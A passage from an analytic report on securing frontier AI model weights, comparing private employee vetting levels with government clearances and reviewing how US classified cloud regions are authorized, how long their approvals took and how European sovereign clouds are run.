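Thiergart and colleagues propose using five private "sensitivity levels" instead of government clearances. The levels range from ordinary employees at level 1 to the custodians of the weights at level 5. Every employee fills in a background form modeled on the government's, and the company checks the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the employee and their references.

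Employees' obligations increase with their level. Those at the first two levels sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. At level 3 they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at level 4 they must also give notice of travel. Custodians also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company rescreens custodians every 13 months and level 1 employees every 18. Only custodians may enter the secure zone without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

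This could be much faster than the government's process, because the laboratory needs no sponsor and doesn't have to wait for DCSA. The task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to, and the clearance times above would make that very hard. The levels depend on access to models, so a laboratory could also apply them to non-citizens.

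But a private company can learn much less about an applicant than a government can. It has no access to intelligence files, so it can't find out whether a foreign intelligence service has already met the applicant. American law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Lying on the federal form is a crime, while an employee who lies on a company form usually risks only dismissal. Private checks are likely to be weakest for people who have lived abroad, and many of the people whom only the private system would admit have done so.

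Thiergart and colleagues call their levels the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but their first open question is whether private vetting is enough. If it isn't, they suggest that laboratories seek government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws. Classified contracts would bring back the sponsorship and citizenship rules. Laboratories might avoid both if the government checked names against its files and returned a simple warning, but Congress would probably have to authorize this.

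### Insiders who held clearances

Government vetting has failed badly too. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance with SCI access when he copied many National Security Agency documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had the same level of access when he posted intelligence reports on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023.

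Both men worked in computer support, which let them reach far more material than they needed. Background investigations are good at finding debts, criminal records, false statements and known foreign ties, but much worse at predicting that someone will later act from conviction or to impress his friends. In Teixeira's case supervision failed as well as vetting. An Air Force inquiry found that superiors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and had not reported it properly. The administrators and engineers who keep laboratories' training clusters running hold similar positions, so laboratories need to limit what each of them can reach as well as check their backgrounds.

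Two famous cases are little evidence of how often clearances fail. A Government Accountability Office (GAO) official told Congress that more than four million people hold clearances, according to the Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap Up*. If ten of them a year deliberately leaked something serious, the same rate among 300 laboratory staff would produce one leak in about 1,300 years. That figure is reassuring only if the risk is spread evenly, and a foreign service that wants the weights would concentrate on those 300 people. It would need to recruit only one who can get the file out.

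Carelessness is far more common than treason among cleared staff. Collins (2026) reports in *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* that DCSA recorded 815 security violations at contractors' sites in fiscal 2025. Nearly 60% were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. Training a model produces many intermediate copies of its weights, and a cleared engineer could accidentally save one outside the region.

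## How is a region approved, and what does approval prove?

Accreditation under ICD 705 covers only the room. Before anyone can put classified information on the computers inside, another official has to approve the system that runs on them. This approval, called an authorization to operate, is a decision to accept risk. The Department of Defense defines an authorizing official as a senior federal official or executive who can formally take responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The official relies on evidence about the system's security measures, so the approval's reliability depends on the quality of that evidence and how well the official judges it.

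### Choosing the controls

American agencies choose most of these measures, known as controls, from a catalog that NIST publishes as Special Publication 800-53. The catalog contains more than a thousand controls, counting optional enhancements. One limits failed login attempts, and another requires records of visitors to the building. Many leave the agency to set details, such as the number of failed attempts allowed.

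Agencies usually start from a ready-made selection of controls, called a baseline, rather than the whole catalog. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves commercial clouds for government use, publishes these baselines. The strictest, FedRAMP High, has 410 controls. According to the Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023), it is meant for unclassified data whose loss could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect, such as law enforcement or health records. FedRAMP High approval doesn't allow a cloud to hold classified data.

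The Defense Department requires up to 47 more controls, depending on the Impact Level. Classified systems must also follow an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, a government body that sets rules for them.

A Secret region may start from a lower baseline than High. *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025), a list on DISA's Cyber Exchange website, labels AWS's unclassified government cloud "IL5 high" but its Secret Region "IL6 moderate". "High" and "moderate" most likely refer to FedRAMP baselines. If so, the Secret Region starts with fewer general controls than the unclassified cloud and has to make up the difference with isolation, approved facilities and cleared staff. A laboratory comparing regions would therefore need the list of controls as well as the Impact Level.

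### From testing to signature

A cloud company that wants to host Secret military data needs a provisional authorization from DISA. Defense Department organizations can then use the service without repeating the whole assessment. As with accredited buildings and company clearances, the company needs a government sponsor. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) describes the steps:

1. A sponsor within the Defense Department sends DISA a request and provides at least two analysts to help with the review.
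2. The company submits its security plan, a description of the system's architecture and a plan for testing it. DISA and the analysts review the documents and approve the test plan.
3. An outside firm, called a third-party assessment organization, tests the controls and reports the results. The company lists the weaknesses it has not yet fixed and says when it will fix them.
4. DISA and the analysts check the evidence, while the company fixes problems and the outside firm tests again.
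5. DISA writes a recommendation, a departmental working group comments on it, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to sign.

DISA can reuse evidence from an earlier FedRAMP approval. It can also issue an interim authorization to test, which lets the company and its first customer start connecting sooner. But DISA warns that analysts who have little experience with the process will prolong the review, so an eager sponsor without experienced staff may not save much time.

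A provisional authorization has an expiration date and may carry conditions. The company must report on its security every month and be reassessed every year. It must also fix or mitigate vulnerabilities within 30, 90 or 180 days, with the shortest deadline for the most serious.

Different officials approve Top Secret clouds. DISA's *CCPG*, an older guide to connecting clouds to military networks, left the Director of National Intelligence's authority over sensitive compartmented information unchanged. Under the director's ICD 503, the head of each intelligence agency appoints the officials who authorize its systems. These officials also work from the NIST catalog, but the public learns little about their individual decisions. When Microsoft announced in 2021 that Azure Government Top Secret had been authorized under ICD 503, it did not say which agency had authorized it.

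| What needs approval | Who signs |
|---|---|
| A building that holds SCI | An intelligence agency's accrediting official |
| An unclassified cloud service for a civilian agency | The agency's authorizing official, after which FedRAMP reviews the evidence |
| A cloud service for military data up to Secret | DISA's authorizing official |
| A Top Secret cloud | An intelligence agency's authorizing official |
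| A military user's own system in the cloud | The authorizing official of that user's organization |
| A cross-domain solution under the Pentagon's main cloud contract | The Defense Department's Information Security Risk Management Committee |

### Why one approval does not cover everything

Cloud companies sell storage, databases, machine-learning tools and other services separately, and each needs approval. Under the Department of Defense contract, a company's catalog must show the authorization status and Impact Level of every offering. When the company releases a new or modified service to commercial customers, it must submit the service for approval at every classification level within 30 days.

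A new region therefore opens with only some of the provider's services. According to Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6, ICD 503*, the Secret cloud offered more than 35 services when Microsoft announced the approval, while 101 Microsoft services had FedRAMP High approval. By 2021 the Secret cloud had 73 services. Azure Government Top Secret opened that year with just over 60, and Microsoft promised to add more.

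There seems to be no newer public count for Microsoft's Top Secret regions. For AWS, Cyber Exchange lists broad types of service but gives no count. AWS's unclassified government cloud is approved for infrastructure, software platforms and finished software, but its Secret Region is approved only for infrastructure, meaning basic computing, storage and networks on which customers install their own programs. This would limit a laboratory less than an ordinary agency, because the laboratory would bring its own software. The laboratory would care more about whether the approval covered enough AI chips and the fast network between them.

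The contract gives companies 18 months from the award to offer the same range of services at every classification level as they do commercially, although the government can grant exceptions. The deadline is a target, and neither Microsoft nor AWS appears to publish how long its services actually take to reach its classified regions.

DISA approves the cloud company's part, and each user's authorizing official must then decide whether to approve the whole system, including whatever the user has built on top. That official should read the outside firm's test report, the list of unfixed weaknesses and DISA's conditions, and order more tests if necessary. A user who rents only infrastructure is responsible for the operating system and applications, while a user of finished software leaves nearly everything to the company. The Department of Defense's *DTM 24-001* holds the authorizing official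 accountable for ensuring that cloud contracts state where the approved system begins and ends.

A laboratory's model could enter this system in two ways. If the laboratory offers it as a separate cloud service through a supplier's classified marketplace, the contract requires at least a provisional authorization for that service. If an agency installs the model on infrastructure it already rents, the agency's own authorization may be enough, which could be quicker. Either way, an updated model might need another review, and laboratories release new models every few months.

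If a laboratory only wanted to protect its own weights, its security chief could approve the system, as under the SL5 draft. But the evidence behind the region's approval goes to government agencies, so the laboratory would have to get it from the cloud company, and some of it might be classified.

### Mock attacks and eight-hour changes

Two terms of the Department of Defense contract provide for testing or changing the running system rather than its documents. The first allows the government to simulate attacks by hostile states on both its own and the company's parts of the cloud. Red teams certified by the National Security Agency (NSA) carry out these attacks from three starting positions. An outsider has no access, an insider has legitimate access to the system, and a "nearsider" has physical access to the hardware but no logical access to the data. One example of a nearsider is a technician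 who replaces failed drives, and large data centers employ many such people.

The government and the company agree on rules in advance for any test attack that could disrupt operations, so the defenders may have some warning. The government doesn't normally publish the results, which makes sense for security but means prospective customers can't compare regions.

The second term requires the company to make security changes within eight hours if the government orders those changes to fix a critical vulnerability or meet a national security need. The contracting officer can give the order orally and do the paperwork later. By comparison, the shortest deadline in routine monitoring is 30 days.

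Eight hours is very little time to get a patch into an air-gapped region, so the contract requires a cross-domain solution for the company's management traffic by the time a classified region opens. The company has up to 180 days more to provide cross-domain solutions for users' data, so it may be able to send in updates months before its customers can transfer files the same way.

The company also has to control its hardware, networks and basic software, and it can lose the contract if it loses that control. If it leases any of this infrastructure, the owner must give it unrestricted physical access, let it make changes quickly, and give 120 days' notice before ending the agreement.

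A laboratory could copy most of these terms without government approval. It could use its lease to demand eight-hour changes, and it could hire private red teams, although these would presumably know less than the NSA about the methods of foreign intelligence services.

### How long approval takes

There seems to be no official average time for granting a provisional authorization at IL6 or an authorization under ICD 503. The closest thing to a timetable is in the Department of Defense contract, which gave companies 60 days after the award to deliver Secret services and 180 days to deliver Top Secret ones, together with the documents needed for approval. These deadlines don't include the government's review of what companies submit, which may take months. Only a company that already had suitable buildings and cleared staff could realistically meet the deadlines.

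The best-documented review covered an unclassified product and took almost five years. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020. FedRAMP started its own review that April and authorized the product on December 26, 2024.

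Very little of that time went into examining the product. By October 2023, when FedRAMP temporarily ended the review, its staff had spent 480 hours on it, or about 12 working weeks for one person, and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. Most of the delay came from a dispute over diagrams that the reviewers wanted, showing where the software encrypted and decrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft's representative said that the government had no standard for such drawings and that "there was always something missing". Members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail.

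The case is extreme, but it suggests that approval depends heavily on how well a company can document its own system. A laboratory whose training software changes every week could find that hard. It could prepare by drawing the same diagrams for its own cluster before it has a sponsor.

### What the reforms have changed

In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced FedRAMP 20x, a new approval process that replaces much of the written description of controls with evidence that software can check. GSA began with services for less sensitive data, which are not the kind of system a frontier laboratory would need.

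FedRAMP is approving services at a record pace with far fewer resources. ProPublica reported that the Trump administration cut its staff to about two dozen and its annual budget to $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that it had made significant reforms to strengthen governance and oversight. Approvals could rise because of better automation or less scrutiny, and the totals alone don't show which. Because DISA reuses FedRAMP's evidence, a weaker FedRAMP review would leave DISA with more work or more undetected problems.

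The Pentagon announced its own reform in September 2025, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to replace slow, document-heavy approvals with automated checks and continuous monitoring. The earlier Department of Defense contract already required companies to supply evidence in a machine-readable format to speed up approval. The department does not seem to have published approval times from before and after the change, and a laboratory would be unwise to plan on a faster IL6 approval until it does.

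### Does approval show that a region can resist attack?

Tony Sager, who spent more than three decades at the NSA, told ProPublica that the approval of GCC High was "security theater". In late 2024, FedRAMP's reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" after examining only two of the product's many services. FedRAMP authorized it anyway, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Agencies could deploy the product during the review, and FedRAMP approved it mainly because refusal would have affected the many already using it.

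Microsoft said it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of the approval. It also said FedRAMP had never sent it the reviewers' harshest findings.

The outside firms that test the controls have a possible conflict of interest, because the cloud company chooses and pays them. A former FedRAMP reviewer said two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA said the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards, and that auditors should report any problems in their formal findings.

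Security documents can also omit important facts. Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain government systems, including GCC High, but its written security plan for the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, but Justice employees learned of the practice from the press. Microsoft has since ended it. A reviewer who only compared the plan with a list of controls could easily have missed the omission.

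Approval has not prevented serious breaches. In 2023, Chinese state hackers stole emails of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China from GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud. FedRAMP had authorized GCC years earlier.

DoD OIG found a different weakness in the last step of the process. It examined five military systems that used approved clouds, and none of the five authorizing officials had reviewed all the required documents about the clouds' risks. All five believed the FedRAMP and Defense Department approvals were sufficient. The Marine Corps official had not asked for the documents, and an Air Force official who claimed to have read some of them could not prove it. The documents listed unfixed vulnerabilities that could let an attacker bypass login checks or gain greater privileges.

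The Army agreed to review its authorization again. The Navy agreed to review the documents but saw no need for a separate new decision on one of its two systems. The Air Force promised better guidance without saying whether it would reconsider its two authorizations, so the inspector general left that recommendation unresolved. The auditors suspected that the problem was systemic, but they did not choose the five systems at random, so their findings can't show how common it is.

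The audit and the investigation suggest that no office may end up taking responsibility for judging a cloud service's security. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. But the officials in the audit had assumed that FedRAMP and DISA had already decided.

This evidence all comes from unclassified clouds, and the audited systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Classified regions have stronger isolation, cleared staff and the red-team tests. They are also less likely to repeat the GCC High mistake, because military contracting rules require a cloud to have Defense Department authorization before the contract award unless the department grants a waiver. But officials could still rely on somebody else's signature at any level, since the system encourages them to reuse earlier approvals. A laboratory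 considering a classified region should therefore ask the cloud company for the latest test report and the list of unfixed weaknesses, and have its own engineers read them.

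## How long did the American classified regions take?

Four companies have built classified clouds for the American government: AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In the best-documented cases, it took between about one and almost three years to get from a contract or public announcement to an approved service. The companies don't publish construction schedules, so the dates below come from their announcements, government notices and trade news. Google and Oracle don't seem to have announced when they started, so the table's times for their later approvals start in December 2022, when both won places on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the Pentagon's main cloud contract.

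| Region or service | Contract or announcement | Build finished | Authorization | Open to users | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret-East | CIA contract, 2013 | Not public | Not public | 2014 | About 1 year from contract |
| AWS Secret | 2017, at launch | By launch | After launch | 2017 | Not public |
| Azure Government Secret | October 17, 2017 | By April 17, 2019 | December 12, 2019, for pilots | July 6, 2020, for the whole Defense Department | Almost 33 months from announcement |
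| Azure Government Top Secret | December 7, 2020 | Shortly before the announcement | By August 2021 | August 2021 | About 8 months from finished build |
| AWS Top Secret-West | December 2021, at launch | By launch | By launch | December 2021 | Not public |
| Oracle, Top Secret | Not public | Not public | February 15, 2022, for the military; August 15, 2023, for intelligence agencies | Not public | 18 months between the approvals |
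| Google, Top Secret | JWCC award, December 2022 | Not public | April 9, 2024 | Not public | 16 months from award |
| Oracle, Secret | JWCC award, December 2022 | Not public | April 22, 2024 | Not public | 16 months from award |
| Google, Secret for the military | JWCC award, December 2022 | Not public | May 28, 2025 | Not public | Almost 30 months from award |
| AWS Secret-West | June 10, 2025 | Not public | By opening | October 22, 2025 | Just over 4 months from announcement |

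The authorization dates for Google and Oracle are the days on which the companies announced them, and officials may have signed somewhat earlier.

The table probably understates how long the process takes. A company may spend a year or more choosing a site, finding a sponsor and preparing documents before it announces anything, and some of that work may be secret. Companies also have no reason to publicize regions that officials rejected or that they abandoned, so all ten rows are successes and the public can't tell how many attempts failed. A few intervals could be too long, since a company may delay opening a finished region until it has customers.

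### AWS and the CIA

AWS opened its first Top Secret region about a year after winning the contract for it. The CIA awarded that contract, Commercial Cloud Services (C2S), in 2013, and WinBuzz's *Microsoft Gains Key Pentagon Security Clearance, Addressing One of Amazon's JEDI Criticisms* put its value at $600 million. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* dates the region's launch to 2014. Both sources give only the year, so the interval could have been anything up to almost two years.

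AWS had run an unclassified cloud for the American government since 2011, so it already knew how to document its systems for officials, which probably helped. It probably also helped that the CIA, as the customer, could authorize the region itself under ICD 503, whereas a military customer has to wait for DISA.

The AWS Secret Region followed in 2017. AWS wrote in the launch announcement that the region "will be assessed and accredited" under ICD 503, so at least part of the review remained at launch. Intelligence agencies could buy the new services immediately through C2S, while other agencies needed their own contract and access to a Secret network. AWS later wrote that in 2017 it had become the first provider accredited at every classification level, so the accreditation may have come within weeks of the launch, but AWS did not give a date.

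AWS opened its later regions with approvals already in place. It described Top Secret-West as accredited when the region launched in 2021. Secret-West opened on October 22, 2025, with services authorized under both ICD 503 and IL6, so intelligence agencies and the military could both use it (AWS, 2025). Either AWS had learned to get approval sooner, or it had started waiting for approval before announcing a launch.

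Secret-West's four-month interval is not a useful estimate of construction time. AWS announced the region on June 10, 2025, according to Intelligence Community News' *AWS Secret-West Region to launch*, and promised to open it the same year, so construction must have been well advanced by then. The eight years between the first Secret region and the second are not a useful estimate either. AWS marketed Secret-West as a way to keep working if one region failed and to serve users in the western United States, and it probably built the region when enough customers wanted those benefits.

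### Microsoft

Microsoft's Secret cloud has the most detailed public record, and it shows how long a company can wait for authorization after its machines are running. Microsoft announced Azure Government Secret on October 17, 2017, and opened two regions to selected customers in a private preview 18 months later, on April 17, 2019. DISA first authorized the service for Secret military data on December 12, 2019, but only for pilot projects and for 90 days (Edwards, 2019, *Pentagon Issues 90-Day Impact Level 6 Accreditation to Microsoft Azure*).

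The restrictions limited Microsoft to four pilot customers, which could not use data from real operations, according to Roger Greenwell, then DISA's chief information officer, in FedScoop's *All of the DOD can now use Microsoft's secret cloud*. DISA extended the authorization in March 2020 with the same restrictions and lifted them on July 6. Unrestricted military use came almost 15 months after the preview, nearly as long as the wait between the announcement and the preview.

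On March 26, 2020, Microsoft announced that Azure Government Secret had provisional authorization at IL6, and advertised its three regions for "production workloads", meaning real operations. By Greenwell's account, military customers had to wait more than three months longer to run those workloads, so the announcement could easily have misled a customer. Intelligence agencies may have had fewer restrictions, because Microsoft had also received approval under ICD 503. A laboratory reading a similar announcement should ask which customers the approval covers and what data they may use.

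DISA (2020) wrote that it had granted the original authorization in February 2019, which would be before the private preview. That date is probably a mistake, since a Pentagon spokesman and Greenwell both gave December 2019.

The July approval was also limited to one year, although DISA can grant up to three. Microsoft therefore had to prepare for renewal soon after opening the service to everyone.

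Microsoft's Top Secret cloud is the best case for measuring how long approval takes after construction. Microsoft said in *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US government data classifications* that it had "recently completed" the new regions and was working with the government on accreditation. Sybert (2020), in *Microsoft Launches Top Secret Cloud Service; Tom Keane Quoted*, reported the announcement on December 7, 2020. The regions became generally available just over eight months later, in mid-August 2021, according to Waters (2021) in *Microsoft Goes Live with 'Top Secret' Azure Cloud for Feds*.

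The formal review could have been longer or shorter than that. Officials normally start approving a secure building's plans before construction, so some of the review must have come earlier. But Microsoft may have received its authorization weeks before it was ready to sell the service.

Microsoft needed less time for this last stage at Top Secret than at Secret, even though the Top Secret requirements are stricter. It had already taken one classified cloud through approval and could presumably reuse many of the documents. It also dealt with different officials. A laboratory that rents space from an experienced cloud company would benefit from that experience, but one that builds its own region would start closer to where Microsoft was in 2017.

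### JEDI and the contracts that followed

The Pentagon took longer to buy a classified cloud than Microsoft took to get one approved. On September 13, 2017, the deputy secretary of defense ordered the department to adopt cloud computing faster, but it did not award a lasting contract for cloud services at every classification level until December 2022, more than five years later.

Much of that time went into the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a single-winner award worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft won it in October 2019. AWS challenged the decision in court, work stopped, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021. Waters attributes the cancellation at least partly to the lawsuit, while Defense News wrote that JEDI "foundered in 2021 after allegations of political interference".

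The JEDI contract required the winner to be able to host Secret work within 180 days and Top Secret work within 270, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft Upgrades Classified Cloud Offering* (2020). For an award in October 2019, those deadlines fell around April and July 2020. Microsoft had a restricted Secret authorization well before the first deadline, but its unrestricted Secret authorization came more than two months late. It missed the Top Secret deadline by over a year. The dispute had stopped work under the contract by then, so Microsoft had less reason to hurry. But Microsoft had announced its Secret cloud two years before the award, and a company starting on the day of the award would have had almost no chance of meeting either deadline.

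In November 2020 the CIA replaced its single-supplier arrangement by awarding a new contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise, to AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. In March of that year, AWS was still the only company cleared to host Top Secret data, according to Nextgov. The new contract gave AWS's competitors a potential customer for Top Secret hosting.

The Pentagon also chose several suppliers the second time. It announced plans for JWCC in July 2021 and awarded contracts to AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle 17 months later, according to *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022). It had planned for the contract to start on June 30, 2022, so the award came more than five months late. JWCC has a ceiling of $9 billion but guaranteed each company only $100,000, so the companies had to invest in classified regions without knowing how much the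 military would buy.

These delays matter to a laboratory that needs a contract to find a government sponsor. It could have its buildings and documents ready and still wait more than a year for an agency to finish choosing suppliers. Working as a subcontractor under an existing contract would avoid most of that wait.

### What JWCC required, and by when

JWCC set tighter deadlines than JEDI, which was reasonable because AWS and Microsoft already had approved regions at both levels. The table gives the deadlines as calendar dates, counted from December 8, 2022, when officials briefed the press on the award. The award itself may have been a day or so earlier.

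| What each company had to deliver | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified services at Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5, from at least two data centers | At award | December 8, 2022 |
| Secret services, from at least two data centers | 60 days | February 6, 2023 |
| Top Secret services, from at least two data centers | 180 days | June 6, 2023 |
| Cross-domain solutions for Secret users | 180 days after Secret delivery | August 5, 2023 |
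| Cross-domain solutions for Top Secret users | 180 days after Top Secret delivery | December 3, 2023 |
| At least three data centers at every level | 18 months | June 8, 2024 |

The dates for cross-domain solutions assume that a company delivered its services on the last permitted day. If it delivered earlier, the cross-domain solutions were also due earlier.

The deadlines covered only the suppliers' work. The Department of Defense set none for the officials who then had to authorize the services, so a customer can't use the schedule to predict when a service will open.

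The rules on data centers partly help a laboratory. They allow classified and unclassified data centers to share a site if the classified one meets the government's clearance requirements. A cloud company could therefore set aside a building on an existing campus, which already has a power supply and a fence, instead of finding new land.

JWCC also required capabilities that a laboratory would not need to guard its own model. At least two of the three data centers had to be 400 miles apart and on separate power grids, and any data center had to be able to take over automatically from another at the same level. Each company also needed network connections to the military on every continent except Antarctica, with a total capacity of at least 40 gigabits per second on each continent. Some of the time that cloud companies spent on their regions is therefore not relevant to a laboratory, which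 could protect its weights in one building and would have more copies to guard if it added sites.

### Google and Oracle

The four companies were at very different stages when they won JWCC. The next table compares their approvals with their delivery deadlines.

| Company | Secret approval for the military | Compared with February 6, 2023 | First Top Secret approval or opening | Compared with June 6, 2023 |
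|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | By December 2019 | More than 3 years earlier | 2014 | About 9 years earlier |
| Microsoft | July 6, 2020, without pilot restrictions | 31 months earlier | August 2021 | Almost 22 months earlier |
| Oracle | April 22, 2024 | More than 14 months later | February 15, 2022 | Almost 16 months earlier |
| Google | May 28, 2025 | Almost 28 months later | April 9, 2024 | 10 months later |

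When the Pentagon announced the awards, its chief information officer, John Sherman, said that JWCC brought cloud computing at all three classification levels. That was true for the department as a whole, but Google had not yet announced an approval at either classified level, and Oracle had no approval for Secret military data.

These gaps do not prove that Google or Oracle broke the contract. Either company could have delivered its services and documents on time and then waited for officials, or it could have delivered late or sent documents that needed a lot of correction. The public dates fit all of these explanations, and a customer would have waited just as long in each case.

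Both companies gained Top Secret approval before Secret approval for the military. Oracle (2022) announced on February 15, 2022, that the Defense Department had authorized its isolated regions for Top Secret/SCI work and for special access programs, which further restrict who may know about them. At the time, its other approvals reached only IL5. The intelligence community's Top Secret authorization followed on August 15, 2023, when Oracle said that government-cleared engineers ran the service from secure operations centers. Oracle (2024) announced IL6 approval for three Secret regions on April 22, 2024, less than seven weeks before JWCC's deadline for having three data centers.

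Google followed a similar order. On April 9, 2024, it announced approval for Google Distributed Cloud Hosted, an air-gapped product. According to Intelligence Community News' *Google Public Sector announces Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, the approval covered Secret and Top Secret work for intelligence agencies but only Top Secret work for the Defense Department. Google announced IL6 authorization, which the Defense Department requires for Secret work, on May 28, 2025 (Palmer, 2025). The Defense Department could therefore use Google's cloud for Top Secret work for more than 13 months before it could use it for Secret work.

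That order is more likely to result from different officials approving each level than from technical difficulty, because the Top Secret requirements are generally stricter. The CIA's 2020 contract may also have led Google and Oracle to put Top Secret first. A laboratory can't assume that approval at a higher level will bring approval at a lower one, so it should choose its first customer before it chooses a level.

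Google is the best available example of how long a late starter takes, although its starting date is uncertain. Counting from the JWCC award, it needed 16 months for Top Secret work and almost 30 for military Secret work. Counting from July 2021, when the Pentagon announced its plans, it needed 33 and 46 months. Google already had enormous data centers, experienced security engineers and a signed contract. A laboratory that tried to become a classified cloud provider itself would have fewer of these advantages, so a plan to finish in under a year would be hard to defend.

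Google Distributed Cloud also differs from a conventional region in that agencies can host and manage it themselves. Its IL6 approval included a separate air-gapped appliance. A smaller system like this might suit a laboratory that wants to serve one finished model to one agency, but it would be much less useful for training.

Weak demand could also have slowed the Secret approvals. All four companies won their first JWCC orders in March 2023, which Defense News reported were worth millions of dollars. Early that year, MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported that bidding would open within weeks for Secret work and in early summer for Top Secret work. In May, three months after the deadline for delivering Secret services, officials were still preparing the first Secret orders, and customers interested in Top Secret services were at an even earlier stage. Google and Oracle may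 have lost little business at first by being late, particularly since the military could give urgent Secret work to AWS or Microsoft.

### The Unified Cloud Marketplace

The Pentagon is now planning JWCC's replacement. It originally called the project JWCC Next and asked companies for information in November 2024. By May 2026 it had renamed the project the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, and DISA's *JWCC Draft Performance Work Statement (PWS)* (2026) described a plan for three contracts:

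- The first is for the largest cloud companies, which would provide basic infrastructure and software platforms.
- The second is for finished software, software platforms and infrastructure from smaller cloud providers.
- The third is for small businesses and other new suppliers with less conventional products.

The draft requirements that DISA published in May cover only the first contract. DISA took questions from companies until June 1 and issued a notice on its buying strategy on June 11. The draft came eighteen months after the first request for information, which is already longer than JWCC took from announcement to award.

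A laboratory could probably sell access to a model under the second or third contract without going through one of the four current suppliers. That might make it easier to find a customer, but the marketplace will offer only services that already have a provisional authorization, so the laboratory would first have to pass DISA's review.

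## What do sovereign clouds outside the United States add?

Governments outside the United States mostly buy cloud services from the same few American companies, so they worry about the supplier as well as data theft. They have tried three designs. AWS built a separate European region run by its own local staff. In France and Germany, local companies run clouds on software from Microsoft or Google. Australia has hired AWS to build a national cloud for its secret data.

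| Cloud | Who runs it | Whose software it uses | Meant for secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | German subsidiaries of Amazon | AWS | No |
| Bleu, France | Joint venture of Capgemini and Orange | Microsoft | No |
| S3NS, France | Subsidiary of Thales | Google | No |
| Delos Cloud, Germany | Subsidiary of SAP | Microsoft | No |
| Top Secret Cloud, Australia | Subsidiary of AWS, with Australia's signals intelligence agency | AWS | Yes |

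### A separate region run by local staff

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, on January 15, 2026. Amazon (2026) plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in it. TelecomTV's *AWS activates sovereign cloud in Europe* reports that this sum covers the years to 2040. Ordinary AWS regions share a few systems, such as billing, with the rest of the company's cloud, but the sovereign cloud has its own. AWS accounts from elsewhere don't work there.

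Amazon owns all of the German holding company behind the region, according to LeMagIT's *AWS EU Sovereign Cloud*. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that only EU residents located in the EU control daily operations, including access to the data centers, and that AWS is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had asked that all staff be EU citizens. According to *AWS European Sovereign Cloud startet* (2026), the BSI also considers it essential that nobody outside can control the cloud or shut it down, including through software updates.

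Updates are a concern because AWS's worldwide teams still write the software. According to AWS's *Design approach*, European staff control the region but can consult specialists elsewhere, and some operational data, such as internal performance measurements, can leave the EU. In an emergency, selected European employees could use a copy of the source code to maintain the services. They would have to repair a very large body of code that other people wrote, which would probably get harder the longer the emergency lasted.

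Customers can encrypt their data with keys they keep outside AWS. AWS also says its Nitro system, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, gives employees no technical way to read what customers run on them. The British security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. But a design review can't rule out mistakes in the finished product or in a later update.

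On October 24, 2026, AWS disconnected the region from its global network for several hours. ETN's *AWS todisti* reports that European staff kept the services running while traffic went over the public internet, and that AWS said customers' applications worked normally. *AWS* (Becker, 2026) had reported the plan the day before, so the staff had time to prepare. The exercise is good evidence that the region can survive a short disconnection, but weak evidence for AWS's contractual promise that it can run "indefinitely", because over months the staff would have to fix newly discovered flaws and find replacement hardware. The exercise also didn't test an air gap, since the region stayed connected to the internet.

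Independent checks had made less progress. Heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud* reported that the BSI's president said at the launch that her agency still had to test whether the cloud could run without its American connections. The first audits covered 69 of the more than 90 services available at launch. They produced Type 1 reports, which examine the design of controls at one moment. The more demanding Type 2 reports, which cover how controls perform over time, were still pending, according to heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*.

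### Local companies running American software

Bleu and S3NS are French companies that run American suppliers' cloud software for customers and hold the administrator rights. Capgemini and Orange each own half of Bleu, which licenses Azure technology from Microsoft, according to the European Commission's merger decision. S3NS belongs to Thales, a French defense and technology company, and runs Google's cloud software.

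Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an unsigned directory entry, says that all S3NS staff are French nationals and that every update passes through a security check under Thales' control. If so, Thales can catch an update that breaks the service or opens a suspicious connection, but it is much less likely to find a well-hidden flaw in millions of lines of code it didn't write.

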